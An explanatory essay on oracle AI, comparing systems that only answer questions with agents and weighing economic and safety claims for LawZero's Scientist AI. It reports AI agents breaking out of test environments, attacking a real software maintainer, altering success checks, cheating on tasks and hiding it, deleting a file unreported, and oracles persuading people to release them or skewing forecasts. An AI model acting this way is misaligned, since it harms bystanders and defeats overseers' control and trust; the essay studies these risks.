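# Oracle AI: could systems that supply knowledge without acting transform innovation and the economy?

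## What an oracle AI is, and how it differs from an agent

An oracle AI is a system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It may predict, explain or propose theories, but people decide what to do with the answers and do it themselves. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed such systems since at least the early 2010s, mostly as a way to use a very capable machine without giving it control over anything. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build something close to one.

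Oracle AI is usually associated with two claims. The economic claim is that better knowledge alone would speed up science, invention and growth. The safety claim is that a system that only answers questions is less dangerous than one that acts. Either claim could be true without the other, because a safe oracle might add little to the economy and an economically valuable one might still be dangerous.

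### Oracles, tools and agents

Suppose a health ministry wants a malaria treatment that works on parasites resistant to existing drugs. If it has an oracle, it must ask a question, such as which of four hundred compounds is most likely to clear the infection, and why. The oracle returns a name, a probability and some reasons. Nothing more happens until a chemist reads the answer and decides to make the compound.

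Tool AI is any AI that computes or advises while a person decides and acts. An oracle is the kind that answers questions. Another kind might score all four hundred compounds for potency, toxicity and cost, and put the scores in a table for the chemist to sort.

An agent is an AI that chooses actions over many steps to bring about a goal. If the ministry told it to develop a treatment, it might read the literature, order samples from a supplier, book time on a laboratory robot, drop half the candidates when the results came in, and write to hospitals to recruit patients, without a person choosing any of these steps. The chemistry could be the same in all three cases, but they differ in who acts on the results of the calculation.

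Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reduced this difference to two programs in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which was then working on how to build "friendly" AI agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Both programs use a fixed data set *D* to calculate the action *A* that would maximise some parameter *P*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool displays *A* to the user, together with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driver free to take another. Nothing in the tool's program instructs it to bring about a high value of *P* in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive.

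The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides AI systems differently, into oracles, genies and sovereigns, in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*). An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator already counts as one, with superhuman ability at a single narrow task. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A genie told to make ten thousand doses of the malaria drug would make them and stop. A sovereign with the objective of ridding the country of malaria would carry on for years, using whatever means worked. Both are agents in the sense above, and Bostrom thinks the difference between them is small. He also holds that the three types are different approaches to keeping control but differ little in what they could ultimately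 achieve, because each could more or less emulate the others.

The word "oracle" describes what a system can do, but not what goals it has, if any. Bostrom's oracle category includes both tools with no goals, such as Karnofsky's tool AI, and rational agents that people have confined to answering questions. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles at the time considered only agents, either "trapped in a box" or carefully designed to want to be helpful. A goalless tool and a confined agent would give the ministry the same answer most of the time, but the agent would have a reason to slant its answer whenever doing so served its goal.

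### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to make that second part more precise in *The Scientist AI*. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.

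Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it favours winning over losing. The less obvious example that Fornasiere and colleagues give is a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to categories, and a little algebra shows what they have in mind. The usual training score for a classifier is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true. If a compound is toxic with probability *p* and the classifier reports *q*, the expected score is

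$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at *q* = *p*. The classifier can do no better than report the true probability. Now let its trainers count every toxic case twice. The first term doubles, the best report moves to *q* = 2*p*/(1+*p*), and a compound with an even chance of being toxic comes out at two-thirds. That tilt is a preference in the LawZero sense. It may be a sensible one for a drug screen, but it came from somebody's choice and not from the data.

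Intelligence, finally, covers learning, memory, and the ability to reason from what one knows.

An oracle has few affordances by definition. Whether it also has goals depends on how people build it, and the proposals that now attract the most attention try to ensure that it has none. The definition doesn't limit how intelligent an oracle can be, which is its appeal. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, estimates how probable statements are and explains why. LawZero wants it to be as intelligent as possible, with almost no affordances and no goals.

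It is less clear how much this improves safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) claims that an AI needs all three properties to risk escaping human control, so eliminating any one would deal with most of the risk. It restricts two of them anyway, for redundancy. The 2026 overview is more careful, and holds only that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. Both papers reason from a definition of agency, and experiments could still contradict their conclusions. Affordances also never quite reach zero, and the 2025 paper concedes that a system sealed inside a test computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it. Its remedy is to narrow the output, because a system that may return only its best estimate of a probability has much less scope to influence people than one that can write a persuasive essay.

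### How training can put goals into a model

Most large models today are trained in two stages, and several later arguments depend on the difference between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes both. In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict the next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model, often by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from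 human feedback) or on whether an answer is factually correct, for instance in mathematics or computer code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

Either stage of training may leave a model with goals that no designer specified. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this implicit agency. People write to persuade and to get things done, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue their aims. The paper claims only that this route is plausible. The case against human feedback is more direct, because it rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it. A model can earn the reward by being right about the malaria drug, or by telling the ministry what it hoped to hear. Researchers have documented the second habit in language models and call it sycophancy. A later section takes up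 the harder question of whether training also produces larger and more persistent goals.

With this in hand one can place existing systems, roughly, on the three scales.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific predictor, such as AlphaFold 3 | Returns the structure of a molecule | Almost none | Narrow |
| Base language model | Returns text | Little of its own, though it imitates people who have goals | Broad |
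| Chat model after human-feedback training | Returns text | Some, towards approval | Broad |
| Agent with tools, such as Claude Code | Runs programs and changes files | High, towards the task in hand | Broad |
| Scientist AI (a design) | Returns a probability, with reasons | None, if the design works | Broad |

Chat models are hard to classify. Their interface looks like an oracle's, and a model that only produces text meets the definition, but its training has rewarded it for how people receive that text. Products also tend to move down the table over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other applications.

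The base model can also move a row or two in the table if engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and can connect its answers to tools or actions. If the scaffold states a goal in every call, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written next, and the whole system behaves like an agent without any retraining. It is therefore safer to assess how agentic the complete system is than to assess the model alone.

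### Predictions, explanations and theories

Epistemic AI is AI whose product is knowledge, whatever its internal design. The term is easy to confuse with "epistemic AI agent", which Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) use in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. They mean a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. One role they foresee for such agents is a "scientist" that designs and runs its own experiments. An oracle is nearly the opposite of such an agent, because it supplies knowledge without acting.

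Knowledge can take the form of predictions, explanations or theories, and the economic claim depends heavily on which of these an oracle can supply. From a prediction, the ministry could learn that a certain compound will clear the infection in, say, sixty per cent of patients. An explanation adds the reason, perhaps that the compound blocks an enzyme the parasite needs to survive. A theory covers cases nobody has asked about yet, so a good theory of how malaria parasites acquire resistance would let chemists judge drugs that do not exist.

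The standard example comes from astronomy. Kepler found geometric patterns that gave the planets' positions in the night sky. Newton found laws that did this too, and that also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. The MIT article *Can large language models figure out the real world?* similarly contrasts centuries of skill in breeding crops and animals with Mendel's discovery of the laws of inheritance.

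A model can have the first kind of success without the second. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained models on the paths of orbiting bodies and then adapted them to other physics tasks. The models consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to these tasks, and behaved as if they had picked up separate rules of thumb for each one. A reply presented in 2026, *From Kepler to Newton*, attributes the failure to missing inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a network towards some kinds of solution over others. The study found that a transformer (the network design behind most language models) can learn the correct law only if it has a few simple, general biases. One version of the model learned a Keplerian method, fitting the parameters of an ellipse without ever computing a force. The studies differ partly in how pessimistic they are, but both imply that accurate forecasts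 do not reveal whether there is a theory behind them. Both also used a law that physicists already knew, which made it easy to check what the models had learned.

"Prediction" can mean two different things here. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, while the Predictor in Scientist AI is supposed to give the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons, much as a scientist proposes a theory.

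### From the 2012 paper to LawZero

The encyclopedia of the forum LessWrong credits Bostrom with the name "oracle AI". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long academic treatment of the idea. It analysed ways of controlling such a system and concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Researchers in this tradition mostly imagined a finished superintelligence and asked how to contain it. Bengio, who turned to safety research in 2023, focused instead on training the system so that it would be unlikely to form preferences in the first place. The 2025 paper acknowledges the resemblance to earlier oracles. LawZero opened in Montréal on 3 June 2025 with just over fifteen researchers (LawZero, 2025), and in July 2026 it released a formal safety case for the Predictor. Scientist AI is still being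 built, and the safety case specifies what some of its parts must do but doesn't give a finished algorithm for them.

### Where the participants part

People who agree on all these definitions still reach opposite conclusions about oracles, and they do so over four questions.

1. **Can developers train a very capable predictor that has no goals?** LawZero thinks so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued long ago that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Much of the safety claim hangs on this.
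2. **Can AI make discoveries without acting in the world?** Bengio and colleagues hold that a system which only estimates probabilities can still design good experiments for people to run. If discovery instead depends on trying things and reacting quickly to the results, agents will pull ahead.
3. **How much economic growth could better knowledge add?** The ministry with the right compound on its printout still needs trials, factories and clinics. The economic claim is only as strong as the share of the delay that came from not knowing.
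4. **Would a knowledge-only AI stay that way?** A short scaffold can turn answers into actions, and anyone in a hurry has a reason to write one.

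## The case for an AI that supplies knowledge and does not act

Human beings understand the world and have goals, and AI developers have mostly tried to reproduce both traits. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed building AI that has understanding but no goals. Such a system, a "probabilistic oracle", would only form hypotheses about how the world works and use them to answer questions. If most of AI's value comes from understanding, people would give up little by building the oracle, and they would avoid the danger of a machine with its own goals.

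The argument has four premises:

1. What researchers know, and how much of it they can think through, limits how fast they invent things.
2. Once somebody has found a piece of knowledge, everyone else can use it at almost no extra cost.
3. An AI can supply knowledge by understanding the world, without having goals in it.
4. People can do the rest, from running the experiments to treating the patients.

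The malaria ministry shows why the first premise is attractive. Its chemists can make and test compounds, but they haven't read everything relevant, and they can't work out in their heads what each of four hundred molecules would do to a parasite. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to speed up research "dramatically", with healthcare among the areas that gain most. They point out that AI has already advanced biology and materials science, and that some of the best results, such as predicting protein structures, did not need an agent. But they mostly assume that missing knowledge is what slows researchers down.

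The second premise is that knowledge can be copied. The name of a working compound is as useful to the fiftieth country as to the first, whereas a hospital bed holds only one patient at a time. If the source of the answers is software, it is also cheap to copy. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, makes this point about intellectual work in general. A human malaria expert can advise one or two ministries, but a hundred ministries could each run their own copy of an oracle and pay only for the chips and electricity.

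Bengio and colleagues' third premise is that a system can model agents, even deceptive ones, without being an agent. Bengio says developers now train models somewhat like actors, first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train a model to be like a psychologist. A psychologist who hears a job candidate say "I agree with you" can consider whether the candidate agrees or needs the job, without wanting the job.

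Under the fourth premise, people still do the physical work. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the AI proposes theories and experiments, people carry out the experiments, and the results go back into the data for the next round. They add that most research stays within one field, so a narrow system trained on that field might often be enough.

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark makes a broader case for tool AI, which he defines in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can deliver almost everything that people are currently excited about, including new medicines, cleaner energy and customised education. In his view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would add little to this for now. He thinks a controllable version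 will be worth the wait, even if it takes another couple of decades. In a talk that year he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024).

Not all of Tegmark's tools are oracles, however. He includes self-driving cars, which act. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2025, he objects only to systems that combine intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy. A self-driving car has intelligence and autonomy but lacks generality, because it can only drive. The kind of oracle Bengio wants would have intelligence and generality but no autonomy. The lives that self-driving cars might save therefore support Tegmark's case but not the case for oracles, which has to rest on benefits that come from people reading an oracle's answers.

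### How answers could speed up invention

The simplest way to use an oracle is to ask it what to try first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ministry's chemists have a library of a million compounds, of which one in 10,000 would clear the infection. Each laboratory test costs $1,000. If a test succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, the average cost of finding one success is

$$\frac{c}{p} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}.$$

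Now an oracle ranks the library, and the chemists test only the compounds near the top, where one in 100 works. The average cost of a success falls to $100,000 because they skip most of the tests that would have failed, though each test costs as much and takes as long as before.

An oracle would have to be very good to manage this. The library contains 100 compounds that work and 999,900 that don't. If the chemists test the top 8,000 and find 80 that work, the oracle has kept four-fifths of the good compounds and rejected more than 99 per cent of the bad ones. If it kept the same 80 but let through five per cent of the bad ones, the chemists would have about 50,000 compounds to test, and each success would cost roughly $626,000. That is still a large saving, but each success would cost about six times as much as before, only because the oracle recognised fewer of the failures.

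A compound that works in a dish must also go through trials in people, which cost the same however the chemists found it. If the trials cost $50 million for each compound, again an invented figure, the total would fall from $60 million to $50.1 million. The oracle would cut the cost of searching by 99 per cent, but the total cost of a treatment by only about a sixth. It would save more if it could also predict which compounds will fail in trials, because trials account for most of the cost.

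Ranking candidates is useful when researchers know what they are looking for. Often they are trying to find out which of several explanations is right, and the best experiment is then the one whose result would tell them most. Bengio and colleagues measure this by information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(T \mid y, e)\big].$$

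Here *H* stands for uncertainty in bits, *T* for the theory, *e* for the experiment and *y* for its result. Suppose the ministry's biologists have two explanations for drug resistance and think them equally likely: either the parasite pumps the drug out, or the drug's target has changed shape. They then have one bit of uncertainty. An experiment that is equally likely to give a positive result under both explanations gains them nothing. An experiment with a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if the pump is responsible, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't, gains them 0.53 bits, a little over half of what they need to settle the question.

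Every number in that calculation is a forecast of what would happen if somebody ran the experiment, so an oracle could supply all of them. Bengio and colleagues propose doing this at scale. Their system would pick a candidate experiment, pick a theory according to how probable it is, and simulate a result assuming the theory is true. Many such simulations would train one network to estimate information gain. Because there are far too many possible experiments to list, that network would help train another to propose informative ones. A guardrail would remove any proposals that looked dangerous, and people would choose among the rest. The later section on AI discoveries examines the evidence on whether such forecasts are accurate enough to replace trial and error in the lab.

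An oracle could also connect findings that no single person has read together. For example, biochemists might describe the parasite's pump in one journal, years after a cardiology journal reported a heart drug that blocks a very similar pump. Few people read both journals, but a model could be trained on both. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that current models already have more general knowledge than any individual human. Training on both findings doesn't ensure that a model will connect them, but an oracle can compare millions of pairs of findings, far more than a committee of specialists would be willing to check.

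The most ambitious use is to propose theories. Scientist AI would weigh each theory by how well it fits the data and how briefly one can state it:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)} \, P(D \mid T),$$

where *L*(*T*) is the length of the theory in bits and *D* is the data. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore begins about a thousand times less probable, and it must fit the data about a thousand times better to draw level. The system would keep all the theories that remain plausible, with their probabilities, and would not settle early on a favourite. Length depends on the language in which one writes the theories down, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this language is an open problem. It matters a good deal here, because an idea that is short in one language can be very long in another.

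### Better public decisions

Knowledge can also improve decisions unrelated to invention. Finnveden's essay, which Forethought published in August 2024, separates AI useful for "understanding", in areas such as forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, from AI useful for "building", in areas such as coding, biological research and robotics. The two call for different methods. Someone building a device can usually test it and model it precisely, while someone advising on policy must combine messy evidence from many fields, wait a long time to learn whether the advice was right, and correct for political bias.

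Finnveden sketches how AI forecasting might develop to meet this. Questions about tomorrow's news provide plenty of data, because one AI system can write the questions, another can answer them, and a third can check the answers against the next day's papers. Questions a few months ahead provide fewer results to learn from, but enough to find out which kinds of reasoning tend to work. Questions years ahead provide hardly any, so forecasters would have to rely on the methods that did well over months. As a further check, Finnveden suggests training a model only on text that is at least thirty years old and seeing how well its reasoning anticipates what happened next. The ministry could use all three ranges, asking whether hospital admissions will rise this week, whether resistance will reach the next province within six months, and whether a vaccine programme would still be worth having in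 ten years.

Finnveden thinks the stakes extend well beyond ministries to the risk of an AI takeover. Almost nobody powerful wants a takeover, so it would most likely follow from what he calls "unforced errors" by people who had underestimated the risk. He says, as a personal judgement, that his estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve if he expected such people to hold reasonable and well-calibrated beliefs about it.

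Decision-makers might not listen to such a system. Finnveden notes that societies already reason worse than their technology allows, because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe. Forecasting with explicit probabilities is useful and inexpensive, yet it never caught on widely among human professionals. He expects AI forecasts to catch on more widely, partly because AI developers are used to scoring their systems numerically and partly because the advantage over human experts will eventually become too large to ignore. That seems plausible for a hospital planner, but less so for a minister who dislikes the answer. He proposes institutional remedies, including a non-partisan agency that uses AI to inform government and several verifying bodies with different political affiliations, so that most people can find one they trust.

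Finnveden's argument is also in tension with the economic claim. He suspects, though he isn't confident, that understanding should advance faster than building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. The malaria screen counts as building under his classification. Someone could accept everything he says about better public reasoning and still not want an oracle that speeds up invention as much as possible.

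### How much ability an oracle would give up

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI systems do not get their intelligence from acting. If he is right, a system that never acts need not be a poor substitute for one that does. Barak thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed set of data. When the data is text, every word gives the model a correct answer to learn from, whereas a system that learns by acting may work for hours and find out only that it failed.

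Barak compares the pretrained model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. By his account, building this predictor took 99.9 per cent of the computation for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a light "adapter" then turned it into a chatbot. He does not deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them, but he expects specialisation, with very large static predictors supplying most of the intelligence and agents using it. On this view, a knowledge-only system would keep the predictor and lose only the adapter.

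The 99.9 per cent figure measures the share of training resources, which is a poor guide to how useful each part of the training was. A small amount of extra training was enough to turn a rather awkward text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. The figure also describes a model from 2022, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. According to Bengio's 2026 account, they now reward models for completing tasks with tools, as well as for correct answers and the approval of human raters. The share that goes to pure prediction is probably a good deal lower now.

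An oracle's designers must therefore decide whether to use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which teaches models to reason. A developer could train a model this way without ever letting it act in the world, but Bengio lists the method among those that make a system goal-seeking, and the long-term plan for Scientist AI avoids reinforcement learning. An oracle built to that plan would give up more than Barak's adapter, unless LawZero finds another way to teach it to reason.

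### What agents did in 2026

Bengio and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle that when a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should look for a safer way to get the same benefits. They therefore do not need to show that agents will probably cause a catastrophe. Events in 2026 made the danger from agents less hypothetical.

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside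 the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5's written reasoning often described real people as part of the simulation, so AISI's researchers tested whether it attacked because it believed this. They replayed the situation, repeatedly editing the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations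 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models between 0 and 13 per cent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

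The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They also learned how to modify the files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded, according to *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of Bengio's September post.

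In that post, Bengio attributes such behaviour to imitation and reinforcement learning, the two sources of unplanned goals described earlier. He adds that after training, a model still behaves as if it were being rewarded. Nobody can specify everything that raters approve of, so the model's goals never exactly match what its developers intended. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so a system may come to pursue those too. Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so he expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train models.

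A rival diagnosis is that the companies had weak security and should build stronger test environments. Bengio replies in a newspaper article, *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة* ("Refusing blind surrender to autonomous AI systems"), that security is only part of the problem, because defences are never perfect and an AI can persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who maintain them. He adds that none of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human engineer. Both diagnoses can be right. Cutting off the internet would have protected the software maintainer in the AISI test, but it would not have changed the model's readiness to attack.

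There is some direct evidence that training is the cause. An August 2026 Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Cheating is common. In July, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

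How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

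| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In the newspaper article, Bengio predicts that incidents will probably become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable, unless developers deal with the root causes. These figures are some evidence against the prediction about frequency. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and cheats least, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more, and some developers have evidently learned to reduce cheating while still building agents. The figures are less relevant to the prediction about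 seriousness, because they measure only how often a model cheats, and an agent that cheats in one run out of 125 could still do a great deal of damage in that run.

This evidence shows that agents can be dangerous, but not that an oracle would be safe, because none of the tests compared an agent with a system trained only to predict. An oracle with no goals could also give a dangerous answer to someone who would misuse it. Bengio told his 2025 audience that very intelligent machines would be dangerous "in the wrong hands" even if people never lost control of them.

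If Bengio is right that imitation and reinforcement learning give a model unintended goals, removing its tools and restricting it to answering questions will not remove those goals. Flattery is already a problem in chatbots that only produce text. The incidents of 2026 are therefore a better argument for training a different kind of system, as LawZero is trying to do, than for trying to turn an existing model into an oracle by restricting it.

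## The case that an AI which only answers questions could still do harm

Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through the people who act on its answers. If it has preferences about the world, it can pursue them by choosing what to say. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this problem in *Thinking inside the box*.

This does not make oracles as dangerous as agents. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, holds that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI because people can more easily agree on what "safe" means. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each give an autonomous AI different values, and each group would think the others' machines unsafe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. An oracle could still fail to meet that standard in at least five ways.

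### Answers that please or steer

The most familiar danger is the sycophancy of today's chatbots, which can do harm without any hidden scheme. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model can harm psychologically vulnerable people by endorsing their dangerous beliefs or plans.

Steering also requires the system to have an aim of its own. To test safety designs against the hardest case, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume an oracle that maximises its reward, would get the greatest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one answer available that would eventually lead people to release it. Such an oracle would give that answer whatever the question was. This follows from the assumptions, so the model cannot show how likely such an oracle is.

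There is a little evidence that an AI confined to a box could persuade people to release it using words alone. Yudkowsky played such an AI in a series of informal experiments, against people who would earn $10 if they refused to let him out. According to the companion paper, he persuaded them in three games out of five. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence of how a ministry would behave, though an AI might be more persuasive than a human.

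### Rewards for long-run accuracy

A system whose only goal is accuracy can still have an incentive to change the world, because some worlds are easier to predict than others. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky warned that a powerful optimiser without human values would be frightening even if it aimed only to answer questions.

The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, shows how this could happen. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the ministry asks every month for ten years whether a certain district will have a malaria outbreak, and the chance is always one half. The best forecast is 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 each month, or 30 over the 120 months.

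Now suppose that one badly wrong forecast in the first month would persuade the ministry to move its spraying teams elsewhere, and that the district would then have outbreaks in 95 months out of 100. The bad forecast adds at most 1 to the oracle's total penalty. Forecasting 0.95 every month after that adds an average of 0.0475 a month, so the total for the decade is less than 7. The oracle's record would improve greatly even though the district had much more disease. A district with almost no outbreaks would be just as predictable, but a reward for accuracy would not favor that outcome over the other.

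The trick works only if the system's reward adds up over many questions. If each answer is rewarded separately and later scores don't count towards it, a bad first forecast only loses reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a reward "episodic" and consider it crucial for one of their designs. Training on a fixed set of past data is even safer in this respect, because no forecast can make the past more predictable. Developers can therefore largely avoid this danger, provided they don't later select models by how well they forecast in use.

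### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction changes the probability of the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data about the world, and use of the model then changes the world so that it no longer matches the data. Prediction markets may already have such effects. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that the probabilities they publish can coordinate voters, donors and traders, and so become self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

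Bank runs are the classic case, because depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to do so. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 if nobody announces anything, and

$$q(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

once a newspaper publishes its oracle's forecast *p*. If the oracle forecasts 0.1, some depositors take fright and the chance rises to 0.18. If it forecasts 0.18, the chance rises to 0.244. The only forecast that comes true is the solution of *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which is 0.5. By publishing the one forecast that will turn out to be right, the oracle makes a run five times as likely as it would have been if nobody had said anything.

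Scoring the oracle for accuracy does not even favour this honest forecast. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

where the first term measures the error in the forecast and the second measures how uncertain the event itself is. At 0.5 the error is zero, but the event is as uncertain as it can be, so the penalty is 0.25. That is the worst penalty any forecast could receive here. If the oracle announces 0, the true chance is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.1. If it announces 1, the true chance is 0.9 and the penalty is again 0.1. The oracle does equally well by falsely reassuring depositors or by frightening them into a run. The logarithmic score used earlier for the toxicity classifier has a milder form of the same defect. Its best forecasts are about 0.04 and 0.96, when the true chances are about 0.13 and 0.87.

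*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is general. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe, as long as their forecasts don't affect events. For every such rule, the paper shows that there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the one that scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, but it penalizes errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can do this in general.

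The response to a forecast need not be a straight line. Oesterheld and colleagues give a curved example:

$$q(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these three forecasts would come true if the newspaper published it. The table lists these forecasts and the two extreme ones, with the penalty for each.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
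|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest and receive the same penalty, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. An oracle that optimized only its score, and was allowed to be slightly wrong, would do best by announcing that a run was certain.

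Developers are unlikely to deliberately train a system to favor forecasts that make themselves come true, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how this could happen anyway. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Competition could have the same effect without any such search. If newspapers keep only the oracles with the best records, they may keep some whose forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling.

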